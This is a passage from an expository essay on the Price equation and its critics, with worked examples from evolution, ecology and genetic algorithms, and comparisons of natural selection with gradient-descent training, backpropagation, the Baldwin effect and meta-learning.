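These differences add up to 0.05, but the total change is 0.10. The type that loses value is also the fitter type, which lowers the total change by an extra 0.05, and both differences include that reduction. In general, they add up to the total change only if the covariance between fitness and Δz is zero, which means that selection and transmission do not interact. If some members leave no offspring, the difference made by selection also depends on what their offspring would have been like, which nobody can observe.

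The test assumes that we could equalize the numbers of offspring without affecting the trait or its transmission. Okasha and Otsuka describe a gene that increases fertility but also makes its carriers move to an area with high radiation, which lowers their survival and raises their mutation rate. This move affects both fitness and transmission, so the terms no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. They recommend drawing the assumed causes as a graph and treating the terms as estimates of quantities in that graph. Iacovacci can read the transmission term as the effect of mutation only because his assumptions rule out other causes.

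Selection between groups raises the same problem. Okasha and Otsuka use the biologist George Williams's example of deer, in which fast deer do better than slow ones, so herds of fast deer do better than herds of slow ones. Suppose fast deer leave three offspring and slow deer one, regardless of their herd. If one herd is 80% fast and another of equal size is 20% fast, the selection term for speed is 0.25. In Price's formula for groups, 0.09 of this is selection between herds and 0.16 is selection within them. Yet moving a deer to the other herd would not change how many offspring it leaves. The part between herds would also be 0.09 if the effect of a deer's own speed were halved and its herd's average speed had an effect of that same size, although the part within herds would then be 0.08. A positive term for selection between herds therefore does not show that a deer's herd affects how many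 offspring it leaves.

### Looking for data that could have failed to fit

Data cannot conflict with the Price equation, but they can conflict with a model combined with it. For example, the breeder's equation predicts a response of 0.10 from a selection differential of 0.25 and a heritability of 0.4. If the average rises by only 0.02, the breeder has to question the heritability or some other assumption. The Price equation would still hold, with a transmission term of −0.23.

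In *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* (2025), van Veelen shows how little a balanced equation can reveal about a model. Price's slope times variance uses the best-fitting straight line, but van Veelen derives a similar identity for every model that contains a constant and a linear term, whatever else it contains. With a curve that includes a squared term, for example, the covariance of fitness with a genetic score p becomes

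Cov(w, p) = β₁Var(p) + β₂Cov(p, p²)

where w is unscaled fitness and β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of p and p² in the best-fitting curve. Both identities hold for any data.

He tested them on 27,500 simulated parents with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In one simulation, the expected number of offspring was 1 + p², so the true linear and squared coefficients were 0 and 1. The identity with the curve gave coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944. The identity with the straight line gave a linear coefficient of 0.984, because a line describes a curve poorly, but its two sides were still equal.

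Gardner can answer part of this, because a poor fit does not make the selection term wrong. In van Veelen's simulation, the slope of 0.984 gives the correct change for that generation. But it does not describe how the score affects fitness, and it would differ in another population. If the scores ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the line that best fits 1 + p² would have a slope of about 0.5.

Van Veelen uses this to test models. If a model is right, the quantities it treats as constant should stay the same when the composition of the population changes. He thinks that biologists who find changing coefficients often blame dynamic insufficiency when the model is actually wrong. In the second process above, the slope of offspring number against the trait falls from 2 to 0 as the second type becomes common. This rules out the model with constant fitnesses but not the rule based on the ratio of shares.

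### Whether an identity can explain

*The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, describes the Price equation as arguably the fundamental theorem of evolution because it holds in all situations. Van Veelen has criticized such uses of the equation since 2005, and in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) he argues that its generality has made its terms meaningless outside certain simple models. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* makes the related objection that the equation uses regression coefficients from statistics to force every model into a linear form, even though statisticians try to avoid doing this.

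Van Veelen's strongest argument concerns Hamilton's rule. Under this rule, altruism spreads if rb > c, where r measures how closely the altruist and the recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the altruist. Biologists have defended the rule as fully general because they can derive it from the Price equation. Van Veelen replies that his many alternative identities are equally general and that each leads to its own version of the rule, so generality cannot be used to decide which version is right.

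Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, so that r is 0. Cooperating costs an individual one offspring, having a cooperative partner adds three, and if both cooperate, each gains two more. The usual derivation defines the cost by regression, which gives 1 − 2p if a share p of the population cooperates. When p is 0.25, the cost is 0.5 and cooperation declines. When p is 0.75, the cost is −0.5 and cooperation spreads. The rule is correct both times, but in the second case the "cost" is a benefit. Adding a separate term for joint cooperation keeps the cost at 1. According to a reviewer of van Veelen, most researchers on the subject use the first approach, while van Veelen favours the second.

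Michael Doebeli and colleagues went further in 2017 and argued that evolutionary theory should start from births and deaths and treat fitness as a derived quantity at best. Relative fitness leaves out a difference between the sieve and the running example. Both have relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, but the living population doubles through births, while the sieve removes half the sand.

Defenders accept that the Price equation is an identity. Frank points out that he called it a mathematical tautology in 1995, long before his critics did. He thinks an identity is valuable if it simplifies derivations or reveals connections. For example, writing 1729 as 1³ + 12³ and as 9³ + 10³ shows that it is a sum of two cubes in two ways, which is not apparent from the digits. Frank also concedes that other methods can solve every problem the Price equation solves, and that it is the wrong tool for many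 problems.

Gardner defends the Price equation as a definition of selection. Van Veelen had compared the equation to the advice that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The definition also shows that natural selection does not require competition for resources, which many biologists have considered essential. One type can increase its share of the population relative to another while both grow without limit.

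Gardner's main example of what the definition has achieved comes from the long debate over whether altruism evolved because it helps relatives or because it helps groups. Researchers can divide the same covariance into the effects of an individual's own trait and of its partners' traits, or into between-group and within-group parts. Gardner concludes that the two explanations describe the same process and that the debate was largely over nothing. The algebra shows that both divisions give the same total, but not whether belonging to a group affects an individual's fitness. In the example of the two herds of deer, selection between herds came to 0.09 even though which herd a deer belonged to had no effect on its fitness.

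In a 2017 philosophical analysis, Victor Luque calls the Price equation a generalization sketch, a framework that helps researchers build specific models. This position accommodates much of what both sides say. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* connects the idea to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose best-known example was Newton's second law. The law takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum, and physicists test those forms instead of the law itself. On this view, the fact that the Price equation cannot fail is not an objection to it. But its success in describing evolution is then not evidence that it explains neural-network training, because each model built from it has to pass its own tests.

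### Measurements that inform decisions

Breeders have long used such a model to predict the effect of selection. Suppose a breeder can choose parents that are 10% above average in one trait, with heritability 0.1, or 6% above average in another, with heritability 0.5. The breeder's equation predicts gains of 1% and 3%, so the second trait is the better choice if a given percentage gain is equally valuable in both. Okasha and Otsuka note that the breeder's equation is almost always false as an exact description of what happened. It is useful because it gives a prediction, and because low heritability can explain why strong selection sometimes has little effect.

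Frank describes how ecologists have adapted the Price equation to compare ecosystems. In Fox and Kerr's method, the members are species and the quantity of interest is a total, such as the amount of plant material a site produces. Suppose two sites share three species, which together produce 42 tonnes at each site. The first site also has two other species that together produce 8 tonnes, for a total of 50. The second has one other species that produces 6 tonnes, for a total of 48.

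| Part of the difference | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Losing two average species (2 × 10) | −20 |
| The lost species produced less than average | +12 |
| Gaining one average species (1 × 12) | +12 |
| The gained species produces less than average | −6 |
| Change in the shared species | 0 |
| Total | −2 |

The second site has fewer species, but the two it lacks were unproductive. A manager who wants to raise production there might therefore add a productive species instead of restoring the missing two. The table alone cannot show that this would work, because a new species might compete with those already there.

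In evolutionary computation, the designer chooses the processes that the Price equation's terms measure. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, picks the better ones as parents, and produces new candidates with operators such as random mutation and crossover, which combines parts of two parents. The standard explanation of why this works was John Holland's schema theorem, which describes how above-average fragments of solutions spread. In 1995, Lee Altenberg argued that the theorem has no implications for how well an algorithm performs. People who drew such implications had assumed that fit parents tend to have fit offspring, and Altenberg used the Price equation to make that assumption explicit.

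Suppose the candidates score 50 on average and the chosen parents score 60. If the operators scramble the parents so much that the offspring average 50 again, the selection term is 10 and the transmission term is −10. The algorithm is then no better than random search, and choosing better parents will not help. The designer needs operators that preserve more of what made the parents good.

In 2004, Jeffrey Bassett, Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong extended the Price equation to show how selection interacts with operators such as crossover and mutation in evolutionary algorithms, so that designers could make better choices. Suppose selection raises the average score by 8 points, crossover lowers it by 2, and mutation lowers it by 7. A designer who saw only the total change of −1 would not know what to adjust, but the separate terms show that mutation lowers the score most.

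Reducing mutation could still be a mistake, because the terms are averages and the designer usually wants one very good solution. An operator that copies parents exactly has a transmission term of zero but never produces anything new. Another operator might lower the scores of 99 offspring in 100 by 5 points and raise the remaining one by 20. Its average effect is −4.75, but if the algorithm keeps the best candidates, that one offspring can matter more than the 99 failures. Altenberg therefore recommended measuring the whole distribution of offspring fitness for parents of a given fitness.

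## Comparing selection with training: what the shared form leaves out

Evolution and training can work very differently, even if models of both pass tests like these. In the earlier examples, selection raised an average from 0.5 to 0.75 and gradient descent moved θ by the same amount. In both cases, the change equaled a slope of 1 times a scale of 0.25. Frank's law does not specify how the slope and the scale came about, or whether a target existed before the step.

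### Where the slope comes from

In selection, a gene's benefit or harm affects how common it becomes only after organisms with and without it have lived and left different numbers of offspring. Training usually calculates the slope of the loss from the network's own formula before changing any parameter.

Frank sees a closer likeness between selection and training. In his 2026 article on the chain rule, he claims that natural selection finds good designs by "implicitly back propagating reproductive success" to genes. Under the chain rule, if a affects y through h, the slope of y against a is the slope of y against h times the slope of h against a. Engineers use this rule to trace a network's errors back to its parameters, and Frank thinks selection does something similar when the genes behind reproductive success become more common.

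His argument covers two different things. One is the product rule, which he treats as a form of the chain rule and which gives the Price equation and Fisher's split. Suppose performance is a × b, and both numbers rise from 1 to 2. Performance rises by 3, from 1 to 4, and the product rule divides the rise as

bΔa + a′Δb = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The Price equation splits a change into parts when we already know its start and end, but it doesn't help anyone find a better a or b.

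The other is backpropagation, also known as reverse-mode differentiation, which is an algorithm. Suppose a tiny network has inputs 1 and 2 and calculates h = a × 1 + b × 2 and then y = ch. Its performance is −(1 − y)². If a is 0.1, b is 0.2 and c is 1, both h and y are 0.5. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backward:

1. The slope of performance against y is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1.
2. The slope against c is 1 × h = 0.5, and the slope against h is 1 × c = 1.
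3. The slope against a is 1 × 1 = 1, and the slope against b is 1 × 2 = 2.

Step 2 saves computation because the slope against h is used for both a and b. If a million parameters fed into h, the same slope could be used for all of them. One could also apply the chain rule from the front, following the effect of a through to the output, then the effect of b, and so on. That gives the same slopes but needs a separate pass for each parameter, whereas backpropagation needs only one pass forward and one back. Training is therefore practical because of the order in which the chain rule is applied.

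The backward pass also requires a slope for every operation. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) notes that the method works for any loop-free network of differentiable operations, though assigning credit becomes much harder as the chain of operations grows longer. Selection needs no slopes, but it also has no backward pass. An organism's whole reproductive success counts equally for every gene it carries, and only comparing organisms can separate the genes' effects. *The Inductive Theory of Natural Selection* (Frank and Fox, 2020) says that, roughly speaking, selection attributes improved fitness to whatever characters are correlated with reproductive success.

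That is why dark colour spread along with the enzyme in the earlier example, although colour had no effect on the number of offspring. Backpropagation gives a slope of zero for a parameter that has no effect, so plain gradient descent would not change it. In the terms of Frank's law, backpropagation computes f itself, while selection produces only the product Mf, which a biologist can try to separate afterwards by regression.

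Frank's comparison works better for what the slopes mean than for how they arise. A parameter's slope is the effect of a small change in that parameter while the others stay fixed. Fisher's average effect is the effect of substituting one gene, averaged over the genetic backgrounds in the population. Frank cites a 2013 result by Lee and Chow that Fisher's average effect corresponds to a causal intervention as the computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defines it. He also notes that interactions hinder both methods. In the product example, both slopes are 1 at the start, so the predicted gain is 2, but the actual gain is 3.

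### Where the scale comes from

The scale in the running example is the variance among the two types. It is 0.25 when their shares are equal and falls to 0.1875 after one round of selection, when the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, whereas the learning rate stays at 0.25 unless the engineer changes it.

| Round | Selection: slope × variance | Average | Gradient descent: slope × learning rate | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
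| 1 | 1 × 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 × 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.1875 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.714 × 0.09 | 0.964 | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.938 |

The two columns of results look alike, but the steps shrink for different reasons. Selection slows mainly because the variance decreases, and gradient descent because the slope flattens near the best value.

The difference shows when conditions reverse. Suppose that after round 3 the first type leaves three offspring and the second leaves one, and that the best value of θ moves from 1 to 0. The slopes are then almost equal, at −1.87 for the population and −1.88 for θ. But the population's variance has fallen to 0.034, so its average drops by only 0.064, to 0.9, while θ drops by 0.469, about seven times as far.

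Selection on unchanging fitnesses eventually removes the variation it depends on, but the variance can rise at first. If the fitter type starts at a share of 0.1, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.1875 in the first round, and it falls only once that type makes up more than half of the population. Frank points out that mutation can take a long time to restore variation after strong selection.

A population also cannot move in a direction in which its members do not vary, however steep the slope, whereas an engineer who knows the slope can still change the parameter. Frank considers this freedom to choose the metric a main difference between learning algorithms and natural selection.

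Evolution strategies are intermediate between selection and training. They infer the slope from trials, as selection does, but their scale is chosen, as in training. The program draws new perturbations with the chosen σ at every step, so the variation cannot run out.

### Whether the target exists beforehand

Every step has a starting state, a rule for change and a final state. Frank distinguishes three ways of using the Price equation, depending on which of these someone already knows.

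| Use | Starting point | What it gives | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Shares before and after | Relative fitness, by definition | The observed shares give 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Inductive | Shares before and after | An inference about the forces behind the change | Did the second type's trait help it? |
| Deductive | Shares before and the fitnesses | Shares after | One and three offspring give 0.25 and 0.75 |

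The descriptive and inductive uses start from the same data, but only the inductive use can reach a wrong answer. Frank and Fox warn that a change in gene frequency may come from random sampling instead of fitness. If the later population has four members and three are of the second type, chance could easily be the explanation, since two equally fit types would produce three or more of the second type 31% of the time. If it has 400 members and 300 are of the second type, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

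Frank and Fox illustrate the deductive use with a wasp that lays its eggs on caterpillars. A biologist calculates how many grandchildren the wasp can expect from sons and from daughters on a large or a small caterpillar, and predicts which sex the wasp will produce on each. If the prediction is wrong, the biologist has left something out of the calculation.

Most learning algorithms are deductive, because someone writes down the loss function before training starts. A step can then fail by raising that loss. With a learning rate of 1.25 instead of 0.25, the step from 0.5 would overshoot to 1.75, and the loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.56. When w comes from the outcome, a step cannot fail in this way, because the type that gained share is by definition the fitter one.

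Frank also describes natural selection as inductive. The conditions that determine fitness are hidden, but the types that do well under them become more common, much as a good hypothesis gains probability. This stretches the word "inductive", as Iacovacci stretches "inference", because the frequencies change but the population draws no conclusion that could be wrong.

In both biology and computing, a target can be set in advance, or fitness can be measured afterwards from the outcome. A dairy farmer who breeds from the cows with the highest milk yield has set a target in advance. Someone who counts how often other developers have copied each of several published networks, and treats the counts as fitness, is measuring fitness from the outcome. Nobody wrote down a target for wild populations, so any claim about what evolution was "optimizing for" is inferred from what happened. For a training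 run, anyone with the code can look up the loss function, although it may not express what the engineers wanted.

### The same change at different levels

Two processes can have identical Price terms and still differ in the level at which selection acts. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2025) gives an example from George Williams. The fossil record shows that horses became larger over time. Larger horses may have done better than smaller ones within each lineage, or smaller horses may have done better within each lineage while lineages of large horses outlasted the others.

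Applying the Price equation twice separates these explanations. Let z_g be the average trait value in group g, and w_g the group's relative fitness. Across groups,

Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + E(w_gΔz_g)

The covariance measures selection between groups. Each product w_gΔz_g then splits again, with the covariance and average taken over the members of that group:

w_gΔz_g = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

(The w_g on the left is needed because relative fitness averages 1 over the whole population but not within every group.)

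Suppose two equally common lineages have average heights of 1.0 and 1.8 metres, and offspring inherit height exactly. In the first scenario, the lineages leave equally many descendants, and selection within each raises its average by 0.1 metres. In the second, the tall lineage leaves three times as many descendants as the short one, so selection between lineages raises the overall average by 0.2 metres, while selection within each lineage lowers its average by 0.1 metres.

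| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between lineages | 0 | +0.2 |
| Selection within lineages | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Selection term with single horses as members | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Transmission term | 0 | 0 |

When the population's members are individual horses, the Price equation gives the same two terms for both scenarios. The nested version can distinguish the scenarios, but only if someone recorded each horse's lineage.

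### Learning that offspring inherit and learning that they lose

Frank uses the same nesting for learning, with selection among individuals as the outer loop and learning within each individual as the inner one. The result depends on whether the next generation starts learning from where its parents started or from where they finished.

Suppose two equally common types are born with skill levels of 0 and 1. Each individual gains 0.5 by practice, then leaves one offspring if it is of the first type and three if it is of the second. If the offspring start at their parents' original levels, average skill at birth rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Practice may have affected how many offspring each parent left, but it has no other effect on the next generation. If the offspring start at their parents' final levels, the average rises to 1.25. The Price equation divides this increase into a selection term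 of 0.25 and a transmission term of 0.5.

Learning can guide evolution even when offspring do not inherit what was learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one pattern of connections improves its fitness. Each connection has a gene that fixes it as present or absent, or leaves it as a switch. During its life, the organism tries random settings of its switches and keeps the right pattern if it finds it. Its offspring inherit the genes but not the settings.

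Without switches there are about a million patterns, and an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With switches, it can do better. The table shows the chance of finding the pattern in 1,000 tries if all the connections the genes fix are correct.

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | Almost 100% |

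With learning, fitness rises gradually as the genes fix more connections correctly, so selection can favour each improvement. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, populations that could learn found the pattern with far fewer than a million organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. Selection put little pressure on the genes to fix the last few connections, because the organisms nearly always learned those anyway. Hinton and Nowlan add that the effect matters only where fitness would not otherwise rise gradually, so biologists who think it usually does have little reason to care about the effect.

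The same structure exists without any selection. Model-agnostic meta-learning is a method for finding one set of parameters that is a good starting point for many tasks. From that start, the program takes a few gradient steps on a task and scores the result. It then discards the learned parameters and adjusts only the starting ones, in the direction that would have improved the final score.

This can favour a start that performs badly before learning. Suppose one task has the loss 2(θ − 1)² and another has ½(θ + 1)². Without learning, the start with the lowest total loss is 0.6. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25 solves the first task from any start, but closes only a quarter of the distance to the solution of the second. The start with the lowest total loss after that step is −1, where the first task's loss falls from 8 to 0.

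*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) uses this arrangement to study brains. It treats evolution as improving the initial state of networks, which then learn but do not pass on their learned weights. It contrasts this with the usual genetic algorithm for neural networks, in which selection does all the optimizing.

Other methods keep what the inner loop learned. Population-based training does this by copying a network's parameters. Frank also includes the look-ahead optimizer, which takes several quick steps and then moves its stored parameters part of the way toward the result. On the loss (1 − θ)², two quick steps from θ = 0.5 reach 0.875, and moving halfway there gives a new stored value of 0.6875. This blending step has only one stored vector and one result, so no alternatives compete, as they would in the selection between groups to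 which Frank compares it. His comparison with Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired, fits better. He applies the Lamarckian comparison to deep Q networks, where the program periodically overwrites a fixed target network with the parameters that another network has learned.

Hinton and Nowlan explain why learned skills are easy for programs to inherit but hard for organisms. Writing a learned skill into the genes would require working out which genetic changes would produce it through development and learning, and the relation between genes and skill is complicated, nonlinear and partly random. A program can copy its learned parameters directly, because learning changes the same parameters that are inherited.

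### Which level training resembles

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether training a neural network is more like evolution or more like an animal's learning within its lifetime, and they hope to use the better comparison to predict how trained systems will behave. In reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching over things such as the brain's architecture and reward function. He contrasts this with the view of Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who consider lifetime learning less important, and he places Yudkowsky closer to them. If Byrnes is right, the nearest counterpart to evolution is the engineers' choice of architecture and reward, and training corresponds to lifetime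 learning.

Some people in this debate use mathematics to support comparing training to evolution, because repeated mutation and selection approximate gradient descent when mutations are very small. In an earlier example, a narrow population followed the gradient. This supports the claim that evolution, under those assumptions, tends to move in the direction that locally improves fitness, as training does with its loss. It does not make evolution a better comparison than lifetime learning, because Borgstede and Eggert also wrote an animal's learning as a covariance, and Frank's law covers both loops of a nested process. The mathematics also does not specify what each process stores. Training keeps its changes to the weights from one step to the next, as a brain keeps what it has learned. But a language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation and lose it when the conversation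 ends. For that kind of learning, the trained weights are the inherited starting point.
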